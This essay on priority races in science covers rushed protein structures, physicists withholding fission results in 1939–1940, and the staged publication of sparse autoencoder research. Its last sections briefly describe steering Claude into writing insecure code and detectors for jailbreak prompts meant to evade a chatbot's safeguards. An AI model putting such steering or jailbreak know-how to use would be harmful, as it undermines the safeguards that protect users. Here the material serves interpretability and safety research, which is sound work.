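A team that fears being scooped can publish sooner by doing less careful work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model a scientist who weighs the improvement from another month's work against the risk that someone else will publish during that month. Important problems attract more competitors, so the model implies that the most important work will be the most rushed and the lowest in quality.

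To test this, Hill and Stein needed to know how important each structure had looked before anyone solved it. They predicted how its paper would rank by citations in its first three years, using the kind of protein, the organism and gene it came from, and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this predicted rank the structure's "potential". The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in the actual rankings, but scientists choosing a project can't foresee its success perfectly either. Hill and Stein mostly compare structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

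Quality here means how well the team did the work, whatever the importance of the protein. Hill and Stein combined three measures that the PDB calculates or checks itself, so authors can't flatter their own results:

- how fine the detail in the X-ray data is;
- how well the model of the atoms fits a portion of the data that the team set aside when building it;
- how much of the protein's backbone is bent at angles that real proteins rarely adopt.

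High-potential structures were over 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams deposited them about two and a half months (11%) sooner after collecting the X-ray data, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. This interval begins after the crystal has been grown, so it doesn't capture any rushing at that step.

Difficulty probably explains little of the quality gap between more and less important proteins. Adjusting for size, a good guide to difficulty, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. The same lead scientists also produced worse structures when they worked on more important proteins, so the gap isn't just due to careless people choosing fashionable topics.

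Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to deposit a wide range of structures, provide the best check on the effect of competition. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, and had much less reason to race. They spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on others, while other scientists spent less time on them. The quality of the groups' structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. If only the difference between the two groups is attributed to competition, then competition made high-potential structures more than four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations worse. Hill and Stein prefer this smaller estimate of the harm to quality and regard it as conservative, since the genomics groups may also have competed a little.

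A rough structure can show what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes more precision. About 35% of the structures from ordinary labs fall short of a commonly cited threshold of detail for drug design. Other scientists eventually redo many of the rushed structures, and the best later versions close about three quarters of the gap between the original quality and the quality the genomics groups would have achieved. On average, the best version appears 4.1 years after the first.

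Redoing a structure usually means starting again with a new crystal, which costs about 120,000 dollars. Hill and Stein estimate that repeats have cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars in total since 1971, depending on the price per structure and on which repeats they count. Even the low figure may be too high as an estimate of what racing cost, because scientists would presumably have redone some of the older structures anyway as their equipment improved.

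### Small samples and other fields

Protein structures have an unusually objective measure of quality. In many other fields, the obvious way to save time is to collect less data. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates scientists who use different sample sizes. Larger samples give more reliable answers but take longer to collect, so a competitor is more likely to publish first. New generations of scientists tend to copy whoever did best. Tiokhin explains in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* that rewarding priority made small samples spread through the simulated population, and tougher competition made this worse.

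The simulation also tested some popular reforms. Making studies harder to start, for instance by requiring scientists to register their plans in advance, improved quality because it discouraged them from running many small studies. Greater rewards for negative results lowered quality by encouraging small studies. These often miss real effects, and scientists could now benefit from publishing the false negatives.

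One reviewer of the paper found its main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions". That is fair for the link between priority and small samples, since the simulation assumes that gathering data takes time and that being late reduces credit. The finding about negative results is harder to predict. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) also provides some evidence from real people in a laboratory game. Players gathered data before guessing the true state of an imaginary world, and they gathered less when they were competing to be first.

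Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment to see how far their results apply elsewhere. They asked some scientists to imagine a project with a greater than 90% chance that another team was doing much the same thing, and told others that the chance was under 10%. Among 309 structural biologists, those told the chance was high expected to finish in 11 months, and those told it was low expected to take 17. The group facing competition scored only 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing code. Competition may have shortened the planned work much more than it reduced the planned checks because the scientists intended to work harder, or because they were reluctant to admit that they would cut corners.

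The survey drew 8,237 complete responses from structural biology and nine other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology. Scientists in every field expected to finish sooner if they had a competitor, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. Structural biologists were much more inclined than the others to expect competition on an important project. This makes sense because their field has a known list of unsolved proteins, and everybody can see which ones matter. The tendency for the most important work to be the most rushed is therefore probably weaker in fields where scientists disagree about what is worth doing.

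The 21% loss of citations may not apply exactly elsewhere either. Hill and Stein think it could be smaller in economics, where two papers on the same question usually differ in method and data, and larger in pure mathematics, where a second proof may add less than a second experiment. Citations are also a poor measure of what a company loses when a competitor brings the same method to market first.

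### Secrecy and the old "hands off" rule

In the 2019 survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated a finding as a working paper or preprint, a version of a paper that its authors make public before a journal has reviewed it. Historians of the field explain this secrecy by pointing out that a team may spend years getting a good crystal, but others can easily copy the work once they have seen the result. Journal policies may also discourage early sharing. A 2020 study that Hill and Stein cite found that 40% of journals had unclear policies on accepting work already posted as a preprint.

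Sharing a partial result used to be safer. In the early days of the field, scientists would announce, often in a paper, that they had crystallised a protein, and by custom others left them to work out its structure. Hill and Stein quote the rule as "hands off". Crystallising a protein is the slow and unpredictable part, while building the model afterwards depends mainly on time and care. The custom let a team claim credit for the crystals without risking being beaten to the structure, so the team had no reason to rush the step where care mattered most. It broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

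Hill and Stein argue that such a rule could work wherever most of the uncertainty comes early. It would also address Boyer's worry about publishing a first step, because the author would keep her lead. But it depends on competitors holding back, and it loses the benefit of having several teams attempt the second step. That loss would be serious in a case like the laser, where the team that published the design couldn't get its own version to work.

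### Scoop protection and preprints

A newer remedy is scoop protection, a journal's promise not to reject a paper merely because someone else has recently published the same result. In 2017 *eLife* announced that it would not penalise a manuscript under review because a similar paper had come out a few weeks or months earlier. Its editors said they knew of researchers who had left out necessary controls for fear of being scooped. *PLOS Biology* adopted a formal scoop protection policy in 2018.

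There is good reason to expect scoop protection to help, because most of the citation loss comes from where a scooped paper appears, which editors control, and because protection led scientists to collect more data in the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues. But Tiokhin himself told Biocompare, a trade publication, that scoop protection is "no panacea". Hill and Stein's races end in 2017, just as these policies were arriving, so we can't tell from them whether authors now take more care. Protection at *PLOS Biology* doesn't help a team that has lost its chance to publish in *Science*. One publisher would share its review dates with Hill and Stein only if it wasn't named, because it didn't want to be seen publishing scooped papers.

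Scoop protection also has a drawback for anyone who wants partial results to come out early, because it makes waiting safer. This is true whether a team uses the time to check its finding or to get ahead on the next one. A journal can limit the second use by keeping the protected period short, and a few months would cover most of the delays in Hill and Stein's late-stage races.

Preprints would instead let scientists claim priority without waiting for a journal, because a preprint's public date shows that they had the result by then. Hill and Stein mention this as a way to reduce the pressure to race, but they don't test it. A preprint helps a scientist who is afraid of losing credit because of slow reviewers, but it also gives competitors the result at once, so it doesn't help one who fears imitation. Imitation seems to be the main fear in structural biology.

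A PDB deposit comes closer to what such a scientist needs, because it records a date while the structure stays secret. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David had argued that a team publishing second can't prove it would have succeeded without the first team's paper. The Leiden team could prove it, because it had deposited its structure eleven weeks before Irvine's became public. It still didn't get equal credit, because the field gives priority to whoever releases a structure first. Journals with scoop protection could use deposit dates to limit that protection to teams that had finished before they could have seen the rival's result.

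## Nuclear fission, 1939–1940: physicists try to withhold results

In 1939 a few physicists proposed recording the dates of results they feared might lead to a bomb but keeping the results secret, much as the Protein Data Bank can do with a deposited structure.

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons, uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus, could turn uranium into much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained this as fission, the splitting of the nucleus in two. Physicists then wanted to know whether fission releases neutrons. If it releases enough, they can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or perhaps a bomb. One neutron per fission isn't enough, because some neutrons escape and others are absorbed by nuclei that don't split, so the exact number was a valuable partial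 result.

### Szilard's request

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission research secret as well, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it safer to assume that it would work.

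On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group working on fission in Paris. He asked for very little, but warned that a chain reaction might make extremely dangerous bombs possible. He said physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for eight weeks. Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski recalled that the French thought Szilard had probably given up the idea. "We simply published," he said. Their note in *Nature* on 18 March showed that fission releases neutrons, but didn't give the number per fission.

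Two groups at Columbia were looking for neutrons released by uranium fission. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons with Uranium*, exposed 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide to slow neutrons and counted the fast neutrons it emitted. Their detector registered about 50 pulses a minute, but only 5 when a cadmium sheet kept the slow neutrons away from the uranium. From the difference and an estimate of the number of fissions, they calculated about two neutrons per fission, which they called "only a rough estimate". Fermi's group had also found neutrons, using a different method.

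The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller urged Fermi to hold the results back. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay publication. Then the French note reached New York, and Fermi argued that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial number was still unpublished. He also thought Joliot would have to give in if Columbia stayed silent, because Columbia could read his results without revealing its own. Ada has the same advantage in Heesen's game when she hides her work and Ben publishes his.

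The cable went to Paris on 31 March, signed by Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Joliot's colleague Hans Halban. It proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, and that the journals delay printing them until publication no longer seemed dangerous. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Weart explains that submitting the papers would certify who had been first. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted it could work. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also promised to cooperate. The main thing the plan still lacked was French agreement.

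| Paper | Sent | Printed | Neutrons per fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halban, Joliot and Kowarski, first note | Early March | 18 March | No number given |
| Szilard and Zinn | 16 March | 15 April | About two |
| Anderson, Fermi and Hanstein | 16 March | 15 April | About two |
| Halban, Joliot and Kowarski, second note | 7 April | 22 April | 3.5 ± 0.7 |

*The discovery of the neutron and its consequences (1930–1940)* (Nesvizhevsky and Villain, 2017) gives the modern figure as 2.41. The French estimate was considerably too high, so a chain reaction looked easier than it was.

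### Why Joliot refused

Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had already reported the Carnegie group's work in February. Szilard answered that this work was harmless because it concerned only the few neutrons that appear seconds after fission. Joliot replied that he had considered the question and wanted to publish now. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* its estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. The Columbia group then gave up on secrecy and told the *Physical Review* to go ahead with publication. The journal had moved Szilard and Zinn's letter from its 1 April issue to its 15 April issue, so the attempt at secrecy seems to have delayed the letter by only two weeks.

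Joliot explained his position in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that he understood Szilard's reasons, but that other people were working on the question, and that journals and newspapers had already reported how much energy a chain reaction might release. He said these were his only reasons. He accepted the principle of an agreement, but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research.

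The letter doesn't mention priority, but Joliot's team later remembered it as one of several considerations. As Weart reconstructs their discussions, they feared that if they kept silent, others would eclipse them and they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power. Science Service had already wrongly described the first French note as confirming an earlier American discovery. The team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from Germany. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he thought power stations would come much sooner than bombs.

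The letter is weak evidence that priority didn't matter, since Joliot was writing to a competitor who had offered to delay his own paper. He also apologised in it that it was too late to cite Szilard's results in the second note and promised to cite them in a later article, so he was certainly thinking about credit. In early May his team filed patents on nuclear power and on a nuclear explosion. But the recollections come from many years later, and the reasons he gave at the time were real. Priority probably mattered mainly because he didn't trust the other laboratories to wait, and the proposed delay would have protected his claim only if they all did.

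The French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem, and Fermi had told them much the same. According to Weart, Columbia was the only other place doing a similar experiment. Like the structural biologists Hill and Stein studied, Joliot's team overestimated the competition, although its one rival was only days behind.

The second French note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson warned his government and began his own experiments. Weart therefore considers the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous. But the British work later encouraged the Americans to expand theirs, so not everything that followed from the note hurt Germany's enemies.

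### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a more general version of this problem, in which several people all want what is best for everyone and each can act without the others' consent. If each relies on her own judgement, someone will act too often, because only one person needs to overestimate the benefits.

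Suppose that five laboratories have the same result and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each independently has a 20% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The result stays secret only if all five judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it comes out 67% of the time. If the laboratories voted and obeyed the majority, it would come out only 6% of the time.

Giving every laboratory a veto would create the opposite problem. If publishing would do good and each of five laboratories recognizes this 80% of the time, all five agree to publish only 33% of the time, while a majority agrees 94% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position discuss the decision and defer to the group, for example by voting. Fermi deferred to the majority in March.

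Joliot's decision to publish in April partly fits the model. Any group with the number could publish it, and although most of the physicists Szilard's circle approached had agreed to wait, one refusal was enough to end the plan. Joliot's first note doesn't fit, because he published it before anyone had asked him to withhold anything.

Joliot also wasn't unusually optimistic about the danger, since Fermi and Bohr thought a bomb unlikely too and doubted that secrecy would work. If the leading physicists had voted in secret, without Szilard there to argue with them, they might well have favoured publication. Joliot had personal motives too, because he stood to lose credit and funding, whereas the actors in the model care only about the common good.

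The most important difference from the example is that Joliot expected someone else to publish. Each laboratory in the example asks whether the world would be better off if the result were published, whereas Joliot had to ask whether his own silence would keep it unpublished. If he thought it wouldn't, he could expect to lose priority and protect nobody. He needed good reason to believe that the others would keep their word. A cable from Weisskopf didn't give him one, and better estimates of the danger wouldn't have either. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

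### Fermi's graphite measurement

In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions hadn't yet come up, and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense". When war broke out in September, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while American physicists mostly kept publishing.

One of the dangerous questions was which material to use as the moderator in a reactor. A moderator slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and a reactor needs one because slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that it absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior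 physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, came to agree with Szilard and asked Fermi to keep the result secret, which he did.

German physicists made their own measurement and concluded in a report of January 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Their programme relied instead on heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart writes only that publishing the American result "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, though popular accounts often say that American secrecy led the Germans to wrongly reject graphite.

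The Germans made the faulty graphite measurement themselves, so withholding Fermi's result at most deprived them of a correction. Historians disagree about how much a correction would have mattered. The physicist Hans Bethe, in *The German Uranium Project* (2000), treats the faulty measurement as a major reason for the German failure. The historian Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), argues that German army officials learned that impurities were to blame and that purer graphite would work. He says they chose heavy water because they thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. If Walker is right, they would have learned little from Fermi's figure, though it might have strengthened the case for paying for purer graphite.

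The secrecy may also have hurt Germany's enemies. The British followed the lead of the French refugees who had brought their heavy-water research to England, and they too considered carbon an unlikely choice of moderator.

### Breit's committee

Szilard was meanwhile trying to set up a system for withholding results, instead of relying on individual favours. He suggested to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, that young physicists receive extra pay for not publishing, since they hadn't yet made their names. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

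Physicists' need to coordinate what they withheld became obvious in June 1940. Louis Turner of Princeton had just predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which would also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley describing the first step of the same process, which they hadn't connected with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

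At the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already proposed that journal editors send him papers they were unsure about printing. He would circulate them to a small committee and tell the editors whether to print them. Physicists who needed a withheld paper could still see it. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official account of the bomb project, dates his proposal to April, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June.

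The arrangement was voluntary, and Smyth reports that it was very successful. Protecting priority can't fully explain that success, because Szilard's cable had offered much the same in 1939. By mid-1940 the French and British had stopped publishing, so Americans had less reason to fear that someone abroad would publish first. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, which made them easy to stop. The German army was also defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

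It also helped that the plan came from a member of the National Academy of Sciences. Szilard, by contrast, had neither a job nor a home in 1939. In Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled leaving Szilard off the list of people he consulted because some physicists were prejudiced against Szilard. Breit also thought many scientists on the bomb project saw it as a way to advance their careers after the war. If so, the project offered some of the compensation Szilard had wanted for them. According to Smyth, war work soon absorbed so many physicists that the committee received hardly any papers.

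Outsiders could infer secret research from the gap in the journals. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had so little non-secret research to print that it was coming out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

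### Two papers that waited

Breit's system worked as he intended when plutonium was discovered. Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, in *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (1946), reported evidence for the new element after bombarding uranium with nuclei of heavy hydrogen. The *Physical Review* received the letter on 28 January 1941 and a second one, confirming the discovery, that March, but printed neither during the war.

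APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that Tate sent 18 withheld letters and articles for publication in March 1946. He asked Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, whether this was wise. Condon agreed that further delay would only harm research, but he was worried about the "spy scare hysteria" and suggested consulting Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that the papers belonged to their authors and that Tate had no legal duty to ask anyone, though asking would be prudent. The plutonium letters appeared in April, with a note giving the date of receipt and explaining that the authors had withheld them voluntarily. Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

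The journal's date helped establish that the discoverers of plutonium were first, roughly as a cryptographic commitment can today. They also got credit because many of the physicists whose opinion mattered had worked on the bomb and already knew who had made the discovery.

Szilard's own paper fared worse. In February 1940, before Breit's committee existed, he sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation showing that a reactor of uranium and carbon would probably work, and asked the journal to hold it. After the war he submitted a shortened version with new notes. Letters to him from Tate and Mitchell of the journal's staff show that the editors would at first accept only the original text. This was sensible, because the original date couldn't be used to establish when he had made later additions. But Szilard had corrected an error a few days after submitting the paper. As proof of the date,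 he produced a copy of the corrected page that he had mailed to himself, postmarked 21 February 1940, and asked the journal to change the paper's date to match. Tate accepted the corrected page in August 1946. By then the Army had asked Szilard not to publish for the time being, citing Patent Office objections that he said he didn't understand.

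## Sparse autoencoders, 2022–2025: an interpretability method published in stages

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, posted an unfinished result on sparse autoencoders on a public forum so that other people could take it further. Szilard had wanted physicists to do nearly the opposite, by dating their results and keeping them secret. Other researchers did take the work further, and by the middle of 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had applied the method to models they were selling. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported, also informally, that the method had disappointed them.

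### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model handles each token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Each number, or neuron, usually stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A likely explanation is superposition. A network may have many more things worth representing than it has neurons, so it represents each one with its own combination of neurons. Researchers call these combinations features. Features overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few are active at once.

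A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate the features. Given a list of activations *x*, it calculates a strength *c*ᵢ for every feature in a long list, with most of the strengths at zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features *f*ᵢ in those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i.$$

Training adjusts the features, and the way the network calculates their strengths, to minimise

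$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i c_i.$$

The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the strengths, scaled by α, which encourages the network to represent each token with only a few features. The formula doesn't specify what any feature means, so researchers have to work that out afterwards, mostly by looking at the text that activates it.

### Conjecture's interim report

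In September 2022 Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which suggested three ways of dealing with superposition. One was to extract the features from an ordinary trained model. Three months later the Conjecture team posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they labelled an interim research report. They had made artificial activations by mixing known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. They were slightly surprised that it recovered the original features. It still did so when they varied the sparsity penalty almost tenfold, and when they gave it room for several times too many features.

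Their results on a small six-layer language model were much weaker than those on artificial data. The diagnostic plots looked so different that the team couldn't tell whether they had found real features. They offered "very weak, tentative evidence" that activations only 256 numbers wide held more than 100,000 features. They warned that if this was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models.

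The report was a partial result in Boyer's sense, since the team expected to "probably continue this line of research". They posted it early so that others could start work in parallel and point out mistakes. They left out the code to save effort.

Sharkey and colleagues did little more work on the project after the interim report. In April 2023 they published *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, which they called "very small and scrappy", and explained that they had had little time for the project. By June all three had left Conjecture. Boyer's and Heesen's models don't allow for researchers who change jobs and drop a project. If the team had waited until they had a convincing result on a language model, they might never have published anything.

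### Two papers in three weeks

Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben were among the outsiders who took up the method. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so they wrote their own, and they posted replications and new findings on the forum through the summer of 2023. Sharkey supervised the project. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in which they applied the method to two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

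To measure how interpretable a feature was, the researchers had GPT-4 describe it from examples. Another model used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On average, the features scored far better than single neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Individual scores varied widely, from −0.11, which means the description was useless, to 0.57 among the first five features in one layer.

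Some features also affected the model's predictions in sensible ways. When the team removed one that was active on apostrophes, the model became less likely to predict an "s" next. But the reconstructions lost information. Replacing the real activations in one layer of the smaller model with them raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed with their paper on 4 October. They studied a model with a single layer and 512 neurons, but trained the autoencoders on 8 billion activation samples and tried between 512 and 131,072 features. Some features were for Arabic script and DNA sequences. Many features reappeared in a second model trained from a different random start. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match there, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that the features weren't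 just accidents of one training run.

Structural biologists in this position would probably have kept quiet about their work. Anthropic had announced its direction more than four months earlier in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, which also thanked Sharkey's team for helpful comments. Four of the competing paper's five authors gave Anthropic feedback on its paper. Three days after Anthropic published, one of them posted *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, which listed what the two teams had done differently. The author thought both teams had been "pleasantly surprised" by the overlap, because each paper partially replicated the other.

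The papers weren't duplicates, which made it easier to be pleased. They covered different models and different parts of the network, and Anthropic had used about 800 times as much data to train its autoencoders. Neither team depended on an editor to release its result, so neither needed anything like a journal's scoop protection. Cunningham's team did go through peer review later, and the conference version appeared the following year (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

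A commenter on the comparison concluded that if several teams were racing for the same easy discoveries, no single team was essential, and slowing the research would require stopping all of them. Joliot had given Szilard much the same answer.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extended the method to a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

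One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to flaws in computer code, flattery, deception and biological weapons. The team warned against inferring too much from these features, since a model can represent lying without being about to lie. The team could also increase a feature's activation by hand. When they raised one for unsafe code to five times its normal maximum, Claude wrote a program with a classic security bug.

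About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The team also thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had taken. Conjecture had raised the same worry in 2022 with far less evidence.

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* came out in June 2024. Its largest autoencoder found 16 million features in GPT-4, and the paper described training changes that left far fewer of them inactive.

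| Date | Published by | Model | Features tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Conjecture | Artificial data and a six-layer model | Possibly over 100,000 in the real model |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | Up to 8 for each number in the activations |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One layer, 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
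| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16 million |

### What the early post earned

Both 2023 papers acknowledged the interim report. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that it had motivated their work. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's team "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", which Anthropic had been exploring as only one of several options. Later, in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, the interpretability company Goodfire listed the report first among its sources on the method. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) still cites it as a forum post.

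After both papers were out, Sharkey estimated in a comment beneath the report that it had brought research on superposition forward by 0.1 to 4 months. Some people had criticised Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results that optimize for impact rather than rigour", and Sharkey argued that two teams' use of the result partly vindicated it. Sharkey is not a neutral judge, but the estimate is modest and fits what Anthropic wrote. A team that was already trying several approaches would probably have reached this one soon anyway.

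The drawback was that some readers forgot who had published first. One person reviewing the post for the forum took it for a reproduction of Anthropic's results, and apologised when Sharkey pointed out the dates. Maiman had the same problem when Bell Labs reproduced his laser. Hill and Stein's work on priority races suggests that this can happen to anyone who publishes before a better-known lab.

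Researchers seem to have kept the credit for their work among specialists. Sharkey was listed last, usually the senior position, on the Cunningham paper. By May 2024 Cunningham worked at Anthropic and had co-authored its paper on Claude. Anthropic (2024) estimated in April of that year that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in this kind of interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. In a field that small, most people who might hire a researcher already know who did what, as the physicists on the bomb project did.

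### Updates instead of papers

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic says there that it would previously have submitted such work to Distill, an online journal known for interactive articles, but Distill had gone on hiatus. The site carries long papers and, since May 2023, short Circuits Updates. Some updates report early work that may become a paper, and others make points too small for one. The team asks readers to treat each update like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper".

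In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team began a similar series and named Anthropic's updates as the inspiration. The series collected work that didn't yet meet the team's standard for a paper, including replications and negative results.

Publishing on a team website avoids the reviewing and much of the writing that Boyer thought would limit how small a publishable step could be. The team can also publish failed attempts and details of method, which rarely become papers. In its May 2023 update, it reported that sparse autoencoders were fragile and sensitive to their settings, which would have been useful to anyone about to train one, including competitors. A company still decides what to publish. Even in its full paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic withheld the model's size for "safety and competitive reasons".

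Sharkey came to regret the figure of 100,000 features because many people read too much into it despite the warnings around it. The report also had a technical mistake, which Smith noticed only while working on the follow-up. The team had divided the penalty by the number of features, which made good settings harder to find.

Informal review caught some problems. In the discussion under Sharkey's comment, a reader worked out a simple example of a flaw in the penalty. An autoencoder with one feature must reproduce the number 2. If it is trained to minimize the squared error plus the size of its output, its best output is 1.5, so it will always undershoot. Templeton and colleagues later listed this effect, called shrinkage, among the significant weaknesses of their autoencoders.

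Anthropic's papers drew criticism too. For the 2023 paper, Anthropic published a replication by Neel Nanda, an outside researcher. He confirmed the main results on another one-layer model, but more than half of his features were hardly ever active, and he couldn't interpret what most of these had in common. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a member of the Cunningham team objected to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature", estimating by eye from Anthropic's graph that the name fitted less than 10% of the times the feature was active.

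### The disappointing results of 2025

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features were better than simpler tools at practical tasks, which the earlier criticism had not addressed. They trained probes, simple classifiers that detect some property of a text from a model's activations, and compared them with probes that used an autoencoder's features. The features brought no consistent advantage, even in difficult conditions where the team had expected them to help. They also remarked that other researchers had published few negative results.

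The researchers had been more hopeful in a forum post a few months earlier. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they explain that they were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results", and that the improvements disappeared each time they looked hard for a good baseline. The early post was therefore misleading, and the extra months of work corrected it.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similarly disappointing result in one of the team's updates. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to recognize harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by "jailbreaks", wording meant to evade a model's safeguards. They then tested the detectors on different prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary probe on the raw activations was almost perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't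 fit the training examples. One that used about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Probes did worse even when the team trained them on the autoencoder's full reconstruction, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent. The features helped the team notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, but Kantamneni and colleagues had found that simpler methods could do this about as well.

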